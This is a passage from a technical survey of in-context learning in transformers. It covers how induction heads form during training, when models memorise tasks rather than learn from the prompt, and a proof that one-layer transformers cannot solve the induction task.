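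But the identity also holds for an untrained network or a nonsense prompt, so it cannot explain why examples improve predictions. The update also depends on the query, because both a and a′ do. After the same three capitals, "Egypt" and "Sweden" would generally need different changes to W, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every question. Dai and colleagues' version gives a single update for all queries, but only because they removed the softmax. Neither identity shows whether the update lowers a loss on the examples, as it would have to if language models learn by gradient descent.

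## How training produces induction heads

An induction head needs a previous-token head's record to find its match, and that record does little for copying until an induction head uses it. Training favours only weight changes that lower the loss immediately, so at first there is little pressure to form either head. Olsson and colleagues observed a phase change early in training, when the heads appeared within a short window. Researchers have since studied why the change is sudden, what sets its timing, and which training texts produce it.

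### Why the change is sudden

A model with three weights shows the same behaviour. Suppose its prediction is the product abc, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The training signal for a is then bc(1 − abc), which is tiny as long as b and c are small. If all three weights start at 0.01 and each changes at a rate equal to its signal, the time they need depends on how many of them are already at 1:

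| Weights fixed at 1 from the start | Time for the others to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| One | 4.1 |
| Two | 0.7 |

In the first row, the loss has fallen by only 23% at time 98, but by 93% 1.4 units later. The last row has no plateau because the remaining weight approaches 1 exponentially.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a similar model, with vectors instead of single weights, to look for the interacting parts of a real induction circuit. They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers on short prompts. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to get the answer from the context. Its accuracy stalled at 50% while it divided its probability between the two labels in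 the prompt, then rose to 99.99%.

The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, meaning that they held those parts in their ideal finished form from the first step and let the rest learn:

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
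| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |

By intervening during training, the researchers found causal evidence that the phase change comes mainly from three parts that depend on one another: the previous-token head, query-key matching, and copying the label into the prediction. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and often treated copying as easy.

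The parts also respond to different features of the data. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Both delayed the phase change. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

A model does not need all the induction heads it forms. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads from the trained model lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and keeping only that head left accuracy at 98%. Models with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but their phase changes came later, so extra heads seem to speed up learning.

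### What starts the growth

If each part's training signal depends on the other parts, a model that starts with none of them should stay on the plateau. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* explains how the model leaves it. The theory covers sequences from random Markov chains with ten symbols and assumes an unlimited supply of chains.

Small transformers trained on such data first predict from how often each symbol has occurred in the sequence, whatever the current symbol is. They stay on this plateau for a long time, then switch abruptly to counting what followed earlier copies of the current symbol. To analyse the switch, the researchers removed the feed-forward layers and used the fact that the symbols are interchangeable. This left a model with eight parameters, plus the preferences of each layer for particular distances. Two numbers dominated its training:

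- **δ** is the extra score that the first layer gives to the previous position.
- **β** is how strongly the second layer favours positions whose record contains the current symbol.

With s_i for the symbol at position i, the attention weights are:

$$a^{(1)}_{ij}\propto e^{\delta\,[j=i-1]}\qquad a^{(2)}_{ij}\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{k\le j}a^{(1)}_{jk}\,[s_k=s_i]\Big)$$

When β and δ are both large, this is the statistical induction head described earlier. When both are zero, each layer averages evenly over the sequence, which gives the plateau prediction. By a rough calculation, the first gain in loss comes from the product βδ. The starting point would then be a saddle, flat to first order in every direction, and nothing would favour two positive values over two negative ones. A more careful calculation shows two small statistical biases that push both β and δ upwards.

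The bias in δ arises because a symbol in a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to reappear two steps later. With ten symbols, the average probability is about 10.8% instead of 10%, because in some tables a symbol often follows itself. The second-to-last symbol is therefore weak evidence about the next one, so attending to it immediately improves the prediction. The first layer contributes this evidence directly to the prediction, along a path that the finished circuit does not use.

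The bias in β comes from the blurred records that the first layer writes before it learns to single out the previous position. Suppose c usually follows a, and a is the current symbol. Wherever c occurred earlier, a probably came just before it, so the record there contains slightly more of a than usual. Favouring records that contain a therefore moves attention towards c, which is likely to come next. At position j, the preceding symbol makes up about 1/j of the record. Adding these contributions over N positions gives H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like the logarithm of N.

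Near the plateau, the two numbers grow at these rates:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N}\qquad\qquad\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N}$$

F is about 0.08 for these chains, and I is a constant that the researchers prove is positive for random tables. Both rates contain 1/N because each position receives 1/N of the attention. The 3 appears because the model on the plateau divides its prediction equally among three paths that all give the same average.

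Both numbers therefore grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. Once they reach about 1, the exponentials in the softmax dominate and the loss drops sharply. β grows faster, so it sets the formation time, which is proportional to N/H_N, or roughly N/log N, when the model trains only on the last prediction in each sequence. If it trains on every position, as language models do, the short contexts early in each sequence reduce the formation time to about 2N/(log N)². Lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols would multiply the formation time by about 3.3 with last-prediction training and 2.6 with training on every position.

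To test the theory, the researchers removed the bias in δ by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of every finished sequence. This destroyed the two-step repetition but left the longer-range statistics intact, so δ could grow only through its interaction with β. Since β is proportional to time, δ's growth rate should be too, which means δ should grow with the square of time. In the original task, both β and δ grew linearly. After the change, β still grew linearly but δ grew quadratically. This is a demanding test because the theory had to predict the new shape of the curve, not just slower growth.

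The predicted N/log N also matched formation times in a less restricted transformer without its first feed-forward layer. In a more standard transformer trained on every position, the other formula held with plain stochastic gradient descent and relative position encodings. More sophisticated optimisers and position schemes introduced effects the theory does not capture. Language models generally use such methods, so the theory is better at explaining why the heads form than at predicting when they form.

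### Why another theory predicts quadratic time

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that induction heads take much longer to form. Each of their prompts contains N pairs of a random item and a random label, followed by a repeat of one of the items. The model has two attention layers with one head each.

They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space throughout training, however large the model is. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the whole data distribution, and that rotating the items, labels or position vectors leaves this distribution unchanged. In their experiments, only three dimensions grew appreciably. These correspond to attending from each label to its item, matching the query to an item, and sending the retrieved label to the output. When they trained only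 these three, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly faster.

The three parts emerge in a fixed order:

1. **Output:** untrained attention returns an average of the context, about 1/N of which is the correct label. This is enough to teach the output weights, in a time proportional to N.
2. **Matching:** the correct label's record contains only a trace of its item, again about 1/N, and its position receives about 1/N of the attention. The training signal is therefore proportional to 1/N², and matching takes a time proportional to N².
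3. **Attention to the item:** with the other two parts in place, the first layer receives a strong signal and learns quickly.

Lengthening the context fourfold would thus multiply the formation time by 16 instead of about 3.3.

Most of the gap probably comes from how often the useful symbol recurs. In both theories, a position's contribution to learning the match is the attention it receives multiplied by the useful share of its record. A ten-symbol Markov chain repeats every symbol many times, so positions throughout the sequence contribute, and their contributions add up to log N/N. In the item–label task, only one position contributes because each item has only one label. The timing proof also places that label at the end of the context, where its record is most diluted, but letting the query refer to any pair should shorten the time only by a logarithmic factor.

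The models differ in other ways that seem to matter less. The output weights in Muşat and colleagues' model start at zero, whereas the Markov model already uses its second-layer average on the plateau. However, learning the output takes only a time proportional to N. Random items also lack the two-step repetition that pushes δ upwards, so attention to the previous item cannot develop before the rest of the circuit. Muşat and colleagues measured squared error instead of the negative log-probability, a choice whose effect is harder to judge. Repeating each item in a fixed share of the pairs would test the main explanation, because the formation time should then move towards N/log N. Ordinary text falls between the two tasks, because common words recur constantly while names may appear only twice.

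### An abrupt transition within the previous-token head

Even the first half of the circuit may appear abruptly when a model trains on it alone. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at every position. They calculated which attention pattern a Bayesian posterior over the weights would favour, given a preference for small weights and the number of training sequences. Here "Bayesian" describes how the model's weights depend on the training data, not how the model reasons about a prompt.

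They reduced the attention pattern to two numbers: the strength of even attention to all positions and the strength of attention to the previous position. With softmax, the theory has two competing solutions, one close to even attention and one that copies. As training data increases, the copying solution improves until it overtakes the other, and the favoured pattern switches abruptly to copying. In their main example, this happened at about 300 sequences. The amount of data required grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of length L.

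Without softmax, attention first spreads evenly over the context and then moves gradually to the previous token. Models trained with Adam, a common optimiser, closely followed the predictions for attention with and without softmax. Theories that remove softmax to simplify the mathematics may therefore miss the abrupt change that occurs with it.

Lavie and colleagues argue that a model's observable behaviour gives no warning of the new ability that appears at the softmax transition. Their experiment does not fully support this claim for an ordinary training run, because it compared separate models trained on different amounts of data, not successive stages of one model. In the Markov-chain theory, β and δ rise steadily throughout the plateau, so someone who measured attention patterns would see the circuit forming even though the loss barely moved. Lavie and colleagues' own formula also predicts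 how much data the transition needs. It is not yet known whether the sharp transition still occurs in a two-layer model, where the previous-token head gets its training signal through the induction head.

### When the heads form in language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured formation times on real text. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web pages, and added existing Pythia models with up to seven billion parameters. They took the formation point to be the first bend in the curve of the highest prefix-matching score. With B for the number of text chunks in each update and C for the number of tokens in a chunk, their fitted formulas are:

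$$\text{updates}\approx\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}\qquad\qquad\text{tokens}\approx 574{,}000\times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens per update, induction heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Larger updates are more informative, but not in proportion to their size, so with 512 chunks per update the heads should need only about 780 updates but 410 million tokens.

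Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. Repeating six of the configurations with other random seeds gave similar formation points. Model size had no significant effect. The dependence on batch and context size may explain why earlier reports of when induction heads form ranged from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

Induction heads formed in fewer updates here when contexts were longer, whereas under both theories of formation longer contexts should slow the process. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to competing effects. A longer context makes the right token harder to retrieve, but it also adds tokens to each update and contains more repeated word pairs. The theories cover only the harder retrieval, while in pretraining the benefits seem to outweigh it. Longer contexts do delay formation when it is measured in tokens instead of updates.

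Forming induction heads early does not guarantee a better model. With training fixed at a billion tokens, split into chunks of 1,024, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 chunks made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64 chunks, the final loss rose again, probably because the model received too few updates.

### Which repetitions make them form

Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the text, while batch and context size help predict when they form. No induction heads appeared with chunks of 16 tokens or fewer. When the researchers selected chunks of constant length to vary how many contained a repeated pair, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but did not significantly change when it began to rise.

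They then generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two properties:

- **Frequency** is how often a token A appears again after an earlier pair A B.
- **Reliability** is how often B follows when A reappears.

After "Mrs Velnak", for example, every later "Mrs" adds to the frequency, and every later "Mrs Velnak" adds to the reliability. Across 60 models, a curve separated the settings that produced induction heads from those that did not:

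$$\text{reliability}\approx 0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this curve, the formula predicts a prefix-matching score of 0.5 for the best head. To reach that score, B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such reappearances, and about 89% if only 1% are.

Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because a head that copies B after every A will usually be wrong when reliability is low. The weak prefix matching under HAPAX, which gave the model no credit for predicting repeated pairs, is consistent with this.

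Repetition alone did not produce induction heads in fully synthetic data. When the underlying process drew each token independently of the one before it, no heads formed by the prefix-matching measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures found partial induction-like behaviour in some of these models. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only when the vocabulary had both a few very common words, as in natural language, and categories of words with similar successors.

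### Several circuits in succession

A task whose answer is missing from the prompt can lead to more than one abrupt change. In Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, each of three tasks assigned its own labels to the same set of items. A prompt showed four items with their labels under one task and then asked about a different item, so the model had to identify the task and recall that task's label from its weights. A two-layer model with one head per layer passed through three phases:

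| Phase | What the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query alone | 30–40% |
| 2 | The query and the labels in the prompt | About 75% |
| 3 | The query and the item–label pairs | 100% |

Labels help even when the model ignores which items they belong to. Take a simpler version with two tasks and K items, in which every item has its own label and no item has the same label in both tasks. The query then has two possible answers. If one of them already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other answer must be right. This happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and the model guesses in the remaining cases:

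$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives 79% with eight items and 56% with 32. Models restricted to the second-phase circuit matched these values closely. The formula also explains why the second phase disappeared when there were many items, because looking at the labels then hardly helps.

Accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels rose as the second-phase circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues propose that similar circuits explain why random labels barely harmed some language models' performance. Their test shuffles labels within a prompt, so the set of labels stays the same and still helps to identify the task. The test therefore doesn't show how a model would perform with labels that carry no information about the task.

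In the final circuit, the first layer joins each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, but the second layer combines information from all the labels instead of copying one. A model that learns to copy could therefore build a part that it later reuses to infer the task. In GPT-2 XL, attention from labels to their texts was strongest in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was strongest in later layers. This matches the small model, but we can't determine the order in which a model's circuits formed from its attention patterns after training.

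With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in phases. The first head learned to rely on the query, while the second developed the circuit that uses the whole context. Attention measurements showed that the second head still went through the label-reading phase. A smooth loss curve in a large model is therefore poor evidence that its circuits formed gradually.

### Growing and looping layers

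How a model is built also affects how induction heads spread through it. A depth-grown model starts training with a few layers and periodically duplicates a block of them, and the copies then learn separately. A looped model applies the same block several times in each forward pass. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared both with ordinary models, at sizes up to three billion parameters.

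Most of the strong induction heads in the final grown model came from heads that already acted as induction heads in early stages of growth and were copied to new depths when layers were duplicated. In looped models, similar patterns recurred each time the shared block ran.

On image–label prompts whose labels changed every time, grown and looped models learned to use the context earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model. But an ordinary four-layer model also did so early, so the advantage may come from starting with few distinct layers rather than from reusing layers. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads form in pretraining, which suggests this result may not carry over directly to ordinary text.

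In the largest language models, the grown and looped models' predictions improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model's did. This gave them higher in-context learning scores, partly because their early predictions were worse. The grown model caught up with the ordinary model at around the 1,000th token and then did better, but the looped model, which has fewer parameters, still had a higher loss than the ordinary model at the end of the text. With eight worked examples of school mathematics problems, the grown model's accuracy was about 7% above the ordinary model's, while the looped model had almost no advantage left.

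Removing the heads that ranked highest for induction hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both in performance with examples and in predicting late tokens. Function vector heads also remained important in these models.

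## When a model memorises tasks and when it learns from the context

An induction head estimates a rule from the prompt. A model trained on a limited set of tasks can instead store those tasks in its weights and use the prompt only to identify which one applies. The two strategies often give almost the same answers on familiar tasks, so success on those tasks doesn't reveal which one a model uses.

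### Two predictors with different priors

Suppose the training data come from K tasks that researchers drew at random from a wider family. The memorising predictor considers only those K tasks, while the generalising predictor considers every task w in the family:

$$P_{\text{mem}}(\text{next})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(k\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt},k)\qquad P_{\text{gen}}(\text{next})=\int P(w\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt},w)\,dw$$

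Both are Bayesian averages over tasks, and they differ only in their prior. As an example, take urns of red and blue balls. Training used two urns equally often, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. The wider family contains urns with any share of red, all equally likely. The table gives each predictor's probability that the next ball is red:

| Urn | Balls drawn so far | Memorising | Generalising |
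|---|---|---|---|
| 80% red (familiar) | 4 red, 1 blue | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 80% red (familiar) | 80 red, 20 blue | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 60% red (new) | 3 red, 2 blue | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 60% red (new) | 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On the familiar urn, the memorising predictor needs fewer draws, but after 100 draws the two predictors hardly differ. On the new urn, more draws make the memorising predictor worse, because it comes to assign almost all its probability to the 80% urn.

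Both strategies use the prompt, so both are in-context learning in the broad sense. Many papers reserve that term for the generalising strategy and contrast it with in-weights learning.

### What in the data favours each strategy

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning emerged when items appeared in bursts and when the data contained many rare classes. It was stronger when an item's meaning could change. Ordinary text has all these properties. For example, a surname may appear ten times in one article and never in the next. One model could do both in-context and in-weights learning when a few classes were very common and most were rare. Recurrent networks did not learn in context from such data, although Xie and colleagues' recurrent LSTMs did well on a different test that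 used tasks from their training data.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived similar effects from the training signal. They studied a two-layer attention-only transformer that can predict the second token of a pair in two ways. An induction head can copy it from the prompt, or a direct path from the current token to the output can supply its usual partner from the weights. The direct path formed first, since it needs only one set of weights to grow and the induction head needs three. Once it predicts the common pairs, those examples stop training the induction head, which then receives only this fraction of its original signal:

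$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

Here f_r is the share of rare tokens, whose partners the model cannot have memorised, and f_v is how often a common token comes with an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, so the induction head's training signal falls by about four-fifths. Burstiness increases the signal by a factor of about b when the relevant pair appears b times in a prompt that contains many other pairs.

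The formula is exact only when the vocabulary is very large and the direct path is fully formed, and the proof simplifies how heads write their output. Still, the formula seems to describe the right parts of the network, because training followed nearly the same course as in the full model when the researchers allowed only those four sets of weights to change.

### A threshold in the number of tasks, and a skill that fades

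The number of training tasks also matters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a weight vector from a fixed set. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer could not solve new problems, and its error closely followed the memorising predictor's. It could solve new problems when trained on many more tasks. In small models, the change came at about 2^11.5 (roughly 2,900) tasks, above which learning curves resembled those of a model trained on unlimited tasks.

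The researchers called the second regime non-Bayesian because the model's predictions differ from those of the best predictor for its training tasks. This label depends on the prior, because the generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the wider family of tasks.

A model can also lose the ability to learn from the prompt as training continues. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic data that a model could solve either by in-context learning or by in-weights learning, which relies on information memorised during training. Across a range of model sizes and datasets, in-context learning appeared first and then gave way to in-weights learning. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it could not be used to detect the change.

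A theory of the two strategies has to explain why a model would learn to generalise when memorising gives a lower training loss, and why it might stop generalising.

### Four phases and a circuit that recognises tasks

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traced both strategies to circuits. Alongside its theory of how induction heads form, it covers two-layer transformers, with feed-forward layers, that trained on a fixed set of K Markov chains with ten symbols. These models passed through up to four phases, each close to one of four predictors:

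| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predicts each symbol by its frequency so far | Counts what followed the current symbol |
| Memorising | Finds the training chains with similar frequencies and uses their tables | Finds the training chains with similar transitions and uses their tables |

Almost all the models began by predicting from symbol frequencies. Those trained on few chains then moved to memorising them, using symbol frequencies at first and gradually transitions between symbols. Above about 94 chains, the models switched abruptly to using an induction head to count what had followed the current symbol. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, they eventually lost this ability and memorised instead. Above 7,000, the researchers expect them to keep generalising however long they train.

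The circuit for memorising from transitions has four steps:

1. The first attention layer acts as a previous-token head.
2. The first feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, λ.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average, φ, is a task vector.
4. The second feed-forward layer, ψ, combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

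$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)\qquad\qquad \text{prediction}=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

Step 2 has to be non-linear. If λ only added a vector for the first symbol to a vector for the second, the sequences a b a b a b a b and a a a a b b b b would have the same average, because each symbol appears in first place equally often in both sequences, and likewise in second place. Giving each pair its own code distinguishes the two sequences, so the circuit needs a feed-forward layer, which an induction head does not need.

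To test this account, the researchers patched task vectors between sequences in a model trained on 128 chains. They saved the vector from a sequence generated by chain A and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain B. The model then predicted the next symbol using A's transition table, but from the row for the current symbol in B's sequence. The vector therefore determines which table the model uses, while the current symbol influences the prediction separately.

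The same kind of circuit can also generalise. A table for ten symbols has 100 entries, and a task vector with at least about 100 dimensions can hold what the model needs to estimate a new table, provided the model has trained on enough chains. The researchers confirmed this by forcing the second attention layer to average evenly, which rules out an induction head. All four phases still appeared once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions.

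### A race and a limit on storage

The threshold near 94 chains appears to depend on whether the model memorises the chains before it forms an induction head. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but the time needed to form an induction head barely changes. If the model's prediction is a mixture θp₁ + (1 − θ)p₂ of two circuits' predictions, each circuit's training signal is proportional to its share of the mixture. At θ = 0.9, the scaling factor is nine times larger for the first circuit than for the second, so a small early lead can determine which circuit prevails, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

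Two interventions raised the threshold, as expected if memorising races against the formation of the induction head. The researchers first slowed the induction head's formation by cutting the gradient on attention to the previous symbol to a tenth, and the threshold roughly doubled. They also sped up memorising by giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The slower gradient is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning. Supplying the chain's identity also changes the problem, because the model no longer has to infer that identity from the sequence.

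Starting weights can also affect which of several competing circuits forms. In a three-layer version of Musat and colleagues' model, three different pairs of layers could form an induction head, and the initial values of two weights determined which pair did. A larger starting weight for one circuit did not reliably make that circuit form.

The evidence for the threshold near 7,000 chains is less direct. A model must memorise to get a lower training loss than the generalising predictor, so the researchers measured how long models generalised before their loss fell below that level. As the number of chains, K, approached 7,000, this time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the time. They also found that models trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them. Extending the decline in memorisation in a straight line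 suggests that models would memorise none at around 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, since no finite run can show that a model will never memorise.

They attribute this limit to storage and tested this in a reduced model with only the task-recognition circuit. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector into a prediction lowered the threshold about tenfold, but changing the depth of the part that encodes pairs made little difference. Recognising a chain therefore seems easier than storing its table and retrieving it.

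### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict the choice of strategy without looking at circuits. They treat training as a second level of Bayesian inference, which shifts weight between the two predictors according to how well each fits the data and how complex it is. After N training steps, the log-odds of memorising are:

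$$\ln\frac{\text{weight of memorising}}{\text{weight of generalising}}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to include every training task, so its penalty grows with their number. The model's output should be a weighted average of the two predictions, with weights that depend on ΔL and ΔC.

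Suppose γΔL is 0.1, α is 0.5 and ΔC is 20. At 10,000 steps the log-odds are 10 − 20 = −10, so the model almost always generalises. The two strategies have equal weight at 40,000 steps. By 90,000 steps the log-odds are +10 and the model memorises. Doubling the complexity penalty moves the crossover to 160,000 steps. More tasks also tend to make the two predictors more alike, which reduces ΔL and delays the crossover further. The time until generalisation fades should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the experiments, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve.

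The researchers tested the formula on urns, linear regression and classifying items whose labels appear in the prompt. For each setting, they fitted three numbers (α, γ and an exponent β in the complexity penalty) to some training checkpoints and used them to predict the model's outputs at others. Across 72 variations of these tasks and models, the predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in regression and agreed with the model's outputs 92% of the time in classification.

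These figures are impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers, but it starts with the exact predictions of both strategies and only has to set the balance between them. It also describes some effects without predicting them. For example, models with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, but the formula matches this only because β is fitted separately for each width and comes out lower for wider layers.

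### Strategies that share a circuit

Strategies that compete during training may also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a new image from one of the two classes. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could find the new image's label in the prompt or recall it from training.

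In-context learning emerged and later faded, after which the model relied on both memory and the prompt. It searched the prompt for the label it had learned for a character's class and copied that label, regardless of which character it stood next to. When the prompt didn't contain that label, accuracy was barely above chance. The researchers call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

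Both strategies used the same second layer, whose heads find a label and copy it. The heads in the first layer changed, switching from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training, the combined models behaved much as the originals had at those times, except at the very start of training.

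Sharing also helped in-context learning emerge. Models trained only on random labels stayed on a long plateau, as in the 2024 experiments by Singh and colleagues. They learned quickly when the researchers gave them the finished second layer from an ordinary run. Second layers from a run that allowed only the memory-based strategy also worked if taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Later ones had apparently become too specialised.

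A small model of the training loss reproduces the rise and fall. With single numbers in place of the researchers' vectors, and 1 as every target, it is:

$$\text{loss}=\big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2+\lambda\,(ad)^2$$

Here b and c are the parts both strategies share, a belongs to in-context learning, d belongs to the memory-based strategy, and the last term penalises having both a and d. Learning a, b and c lowers the loss to μ, and learning d instead of a lowers it to zero. In the researchers' version, d is a longer vector and takes longer to learn, so a rises first and later falls back.

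If μ is zero, nothing makes the faster strategy fade. The researchers created a similar condition in real data by making the matching character in the prompt identical to the query image, so that matching within the prompt was no longer harder than recalling a label, and in-context learning persisted. The trade-off between loss and complexity also predicts this, because the change removes most of the memory-based strategy's advantage in loss.

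### Where the race and the trade-off disagree

Both accounts predict that models trained on an intermediate number of tasks will generalise first and memorise later, but their predictions differ near the lower threshold. Under the trade-off, two runs with the same data and training length should have the same balance of strategies, with an even blend at the crossover. Under the race, small differences in the starting weights should push each run towards one strategy or the other. The results matched the race's prediction when models were trained on 94 chains from 64 starting seeds. Each model either formed an induction head early or still had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

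The experiment that slowed the gradient is also evidence for the race explanation at this threshold. Slowing the gradient did not change the loss or complexity of either predictor, so the trade-off could explain the shift only if its constants were refitted. This does not refute the formula for the tasks Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to, which did not include Markov chains. In their urn task, the generalising predictor only counts colours, so the model does not need to form an induction head.

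If a storage limit prevents memorising, a model trained on very many tasks can keep generalising forever. Under the trade-off, the model will eventually memorise as long as doing so lowers the loss, though this may take extremely long. On the urn task, models kept drifting slowly towards memorising even at high diversity. Wurgaft and colleagues contrast this with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that further training only brings such models closer to the generalising predictor. A drift towards memorising above 7,000 chains would be evidence against the proposed storage limit, but finding no drift in a run of practical length would be consistent with both accounts.

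### Reading a test of generalisation

A useful test needs prompts on which the strategies give different answers. In the urn example, 100 draws from a new urn separate the strategies clearly, but 100 draws from a familiar one cannot. The 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues included a test that swapped the two labels in the prompt. A model scores 1 if it follows the prompt and 0 if it follows its memory. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the two strategies are equally strong or that the model is guessing, so the researchers also tested each strategy separately. They could detect the memory-based strategy only when the prompt contained the right label, so removing every label the model might copy would have made it look as if the model had memorised almost nothing.

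The result also applies to a particular stage of training, since a model that solves new tasks now may stop doing so with more training. Near the lower threshold, a model from another run on the same data may never learn to solve them. Success on new tasks also doesn't show which circuit the model uses, because a task vector with enough dimensions can support generalisation without an induction head.

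A model can use different strategies on different tasks, and its average score may not show this. Some of the Markov-chain models memorised only some of their chains. The researchers identified those chains by comparing the model's loss on each chain with the generalising predictor's. They counted a chain as memorised only if the model's loss was lower by more than 0.001 nats, because models with an unlimited supply of chains showed chance differences of about that size.

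## Limits on retrieval from depth, memory and length

Some limits on retrieval follow from a model's depth or memory and hold for every setting of its weights, so training cannot remove them. Most of the proofs concern the worst case. They show that a model must fail on some prompts, but those prompts may look nothing like the ones people write.

### Why one layer is not enough

An induction head matches the current token against records that an earlier layer wrote. A one-layer model has no such records, but with enough heads and a wide enough residual stream it might make up for the missing layer by brute force. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, worked out how large it would have to be. They define size as:

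size = (number of heads) × (embedding dimension) × (bits of precision)

A one-layer model must grow in size at least in proportion to n to solve the induction task on every sequence of n tokens. A two-layer model can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with log n.

The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob knows the position of the one bit he needs. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing which bit that is. Her message must be at least k bits long, because with fewer bits two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob could not reliably recover a bit on which they differ.

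A one-layer transformer that solved the induction task would let them cheat. Suppose Alice has four bits and Bob needs the third. They write this sequence:

0 f₁ 0 f₂ ? f₃ 0 f₄ ?

Alice fills in the f's, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs. The last token is also a question mark, so the right prediction is whatever followed the earlier one, which is f₃. The output of one attention head at the last position is:

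$$\frac{A+B}{Z_A+Z_B}$$

A is the sum of Alice's values, each multiplied by its exponentiated match score, and Z_A is the sum of her exponentiated scores. B and Z_B are the same sums for the other tokens. In a single layer, each score depends only on the final question mark, one earlier token and that token's position, so Alice can calculate A and Z_A without knowing which bit Bob wants. She sends both for every head, which takes a number of bits proportional to the model's size. Bob then finishes the calculation and gets his bit. Since no message shorter than k bits can work, the model's size must be at least proportional to k, which is about half of n.

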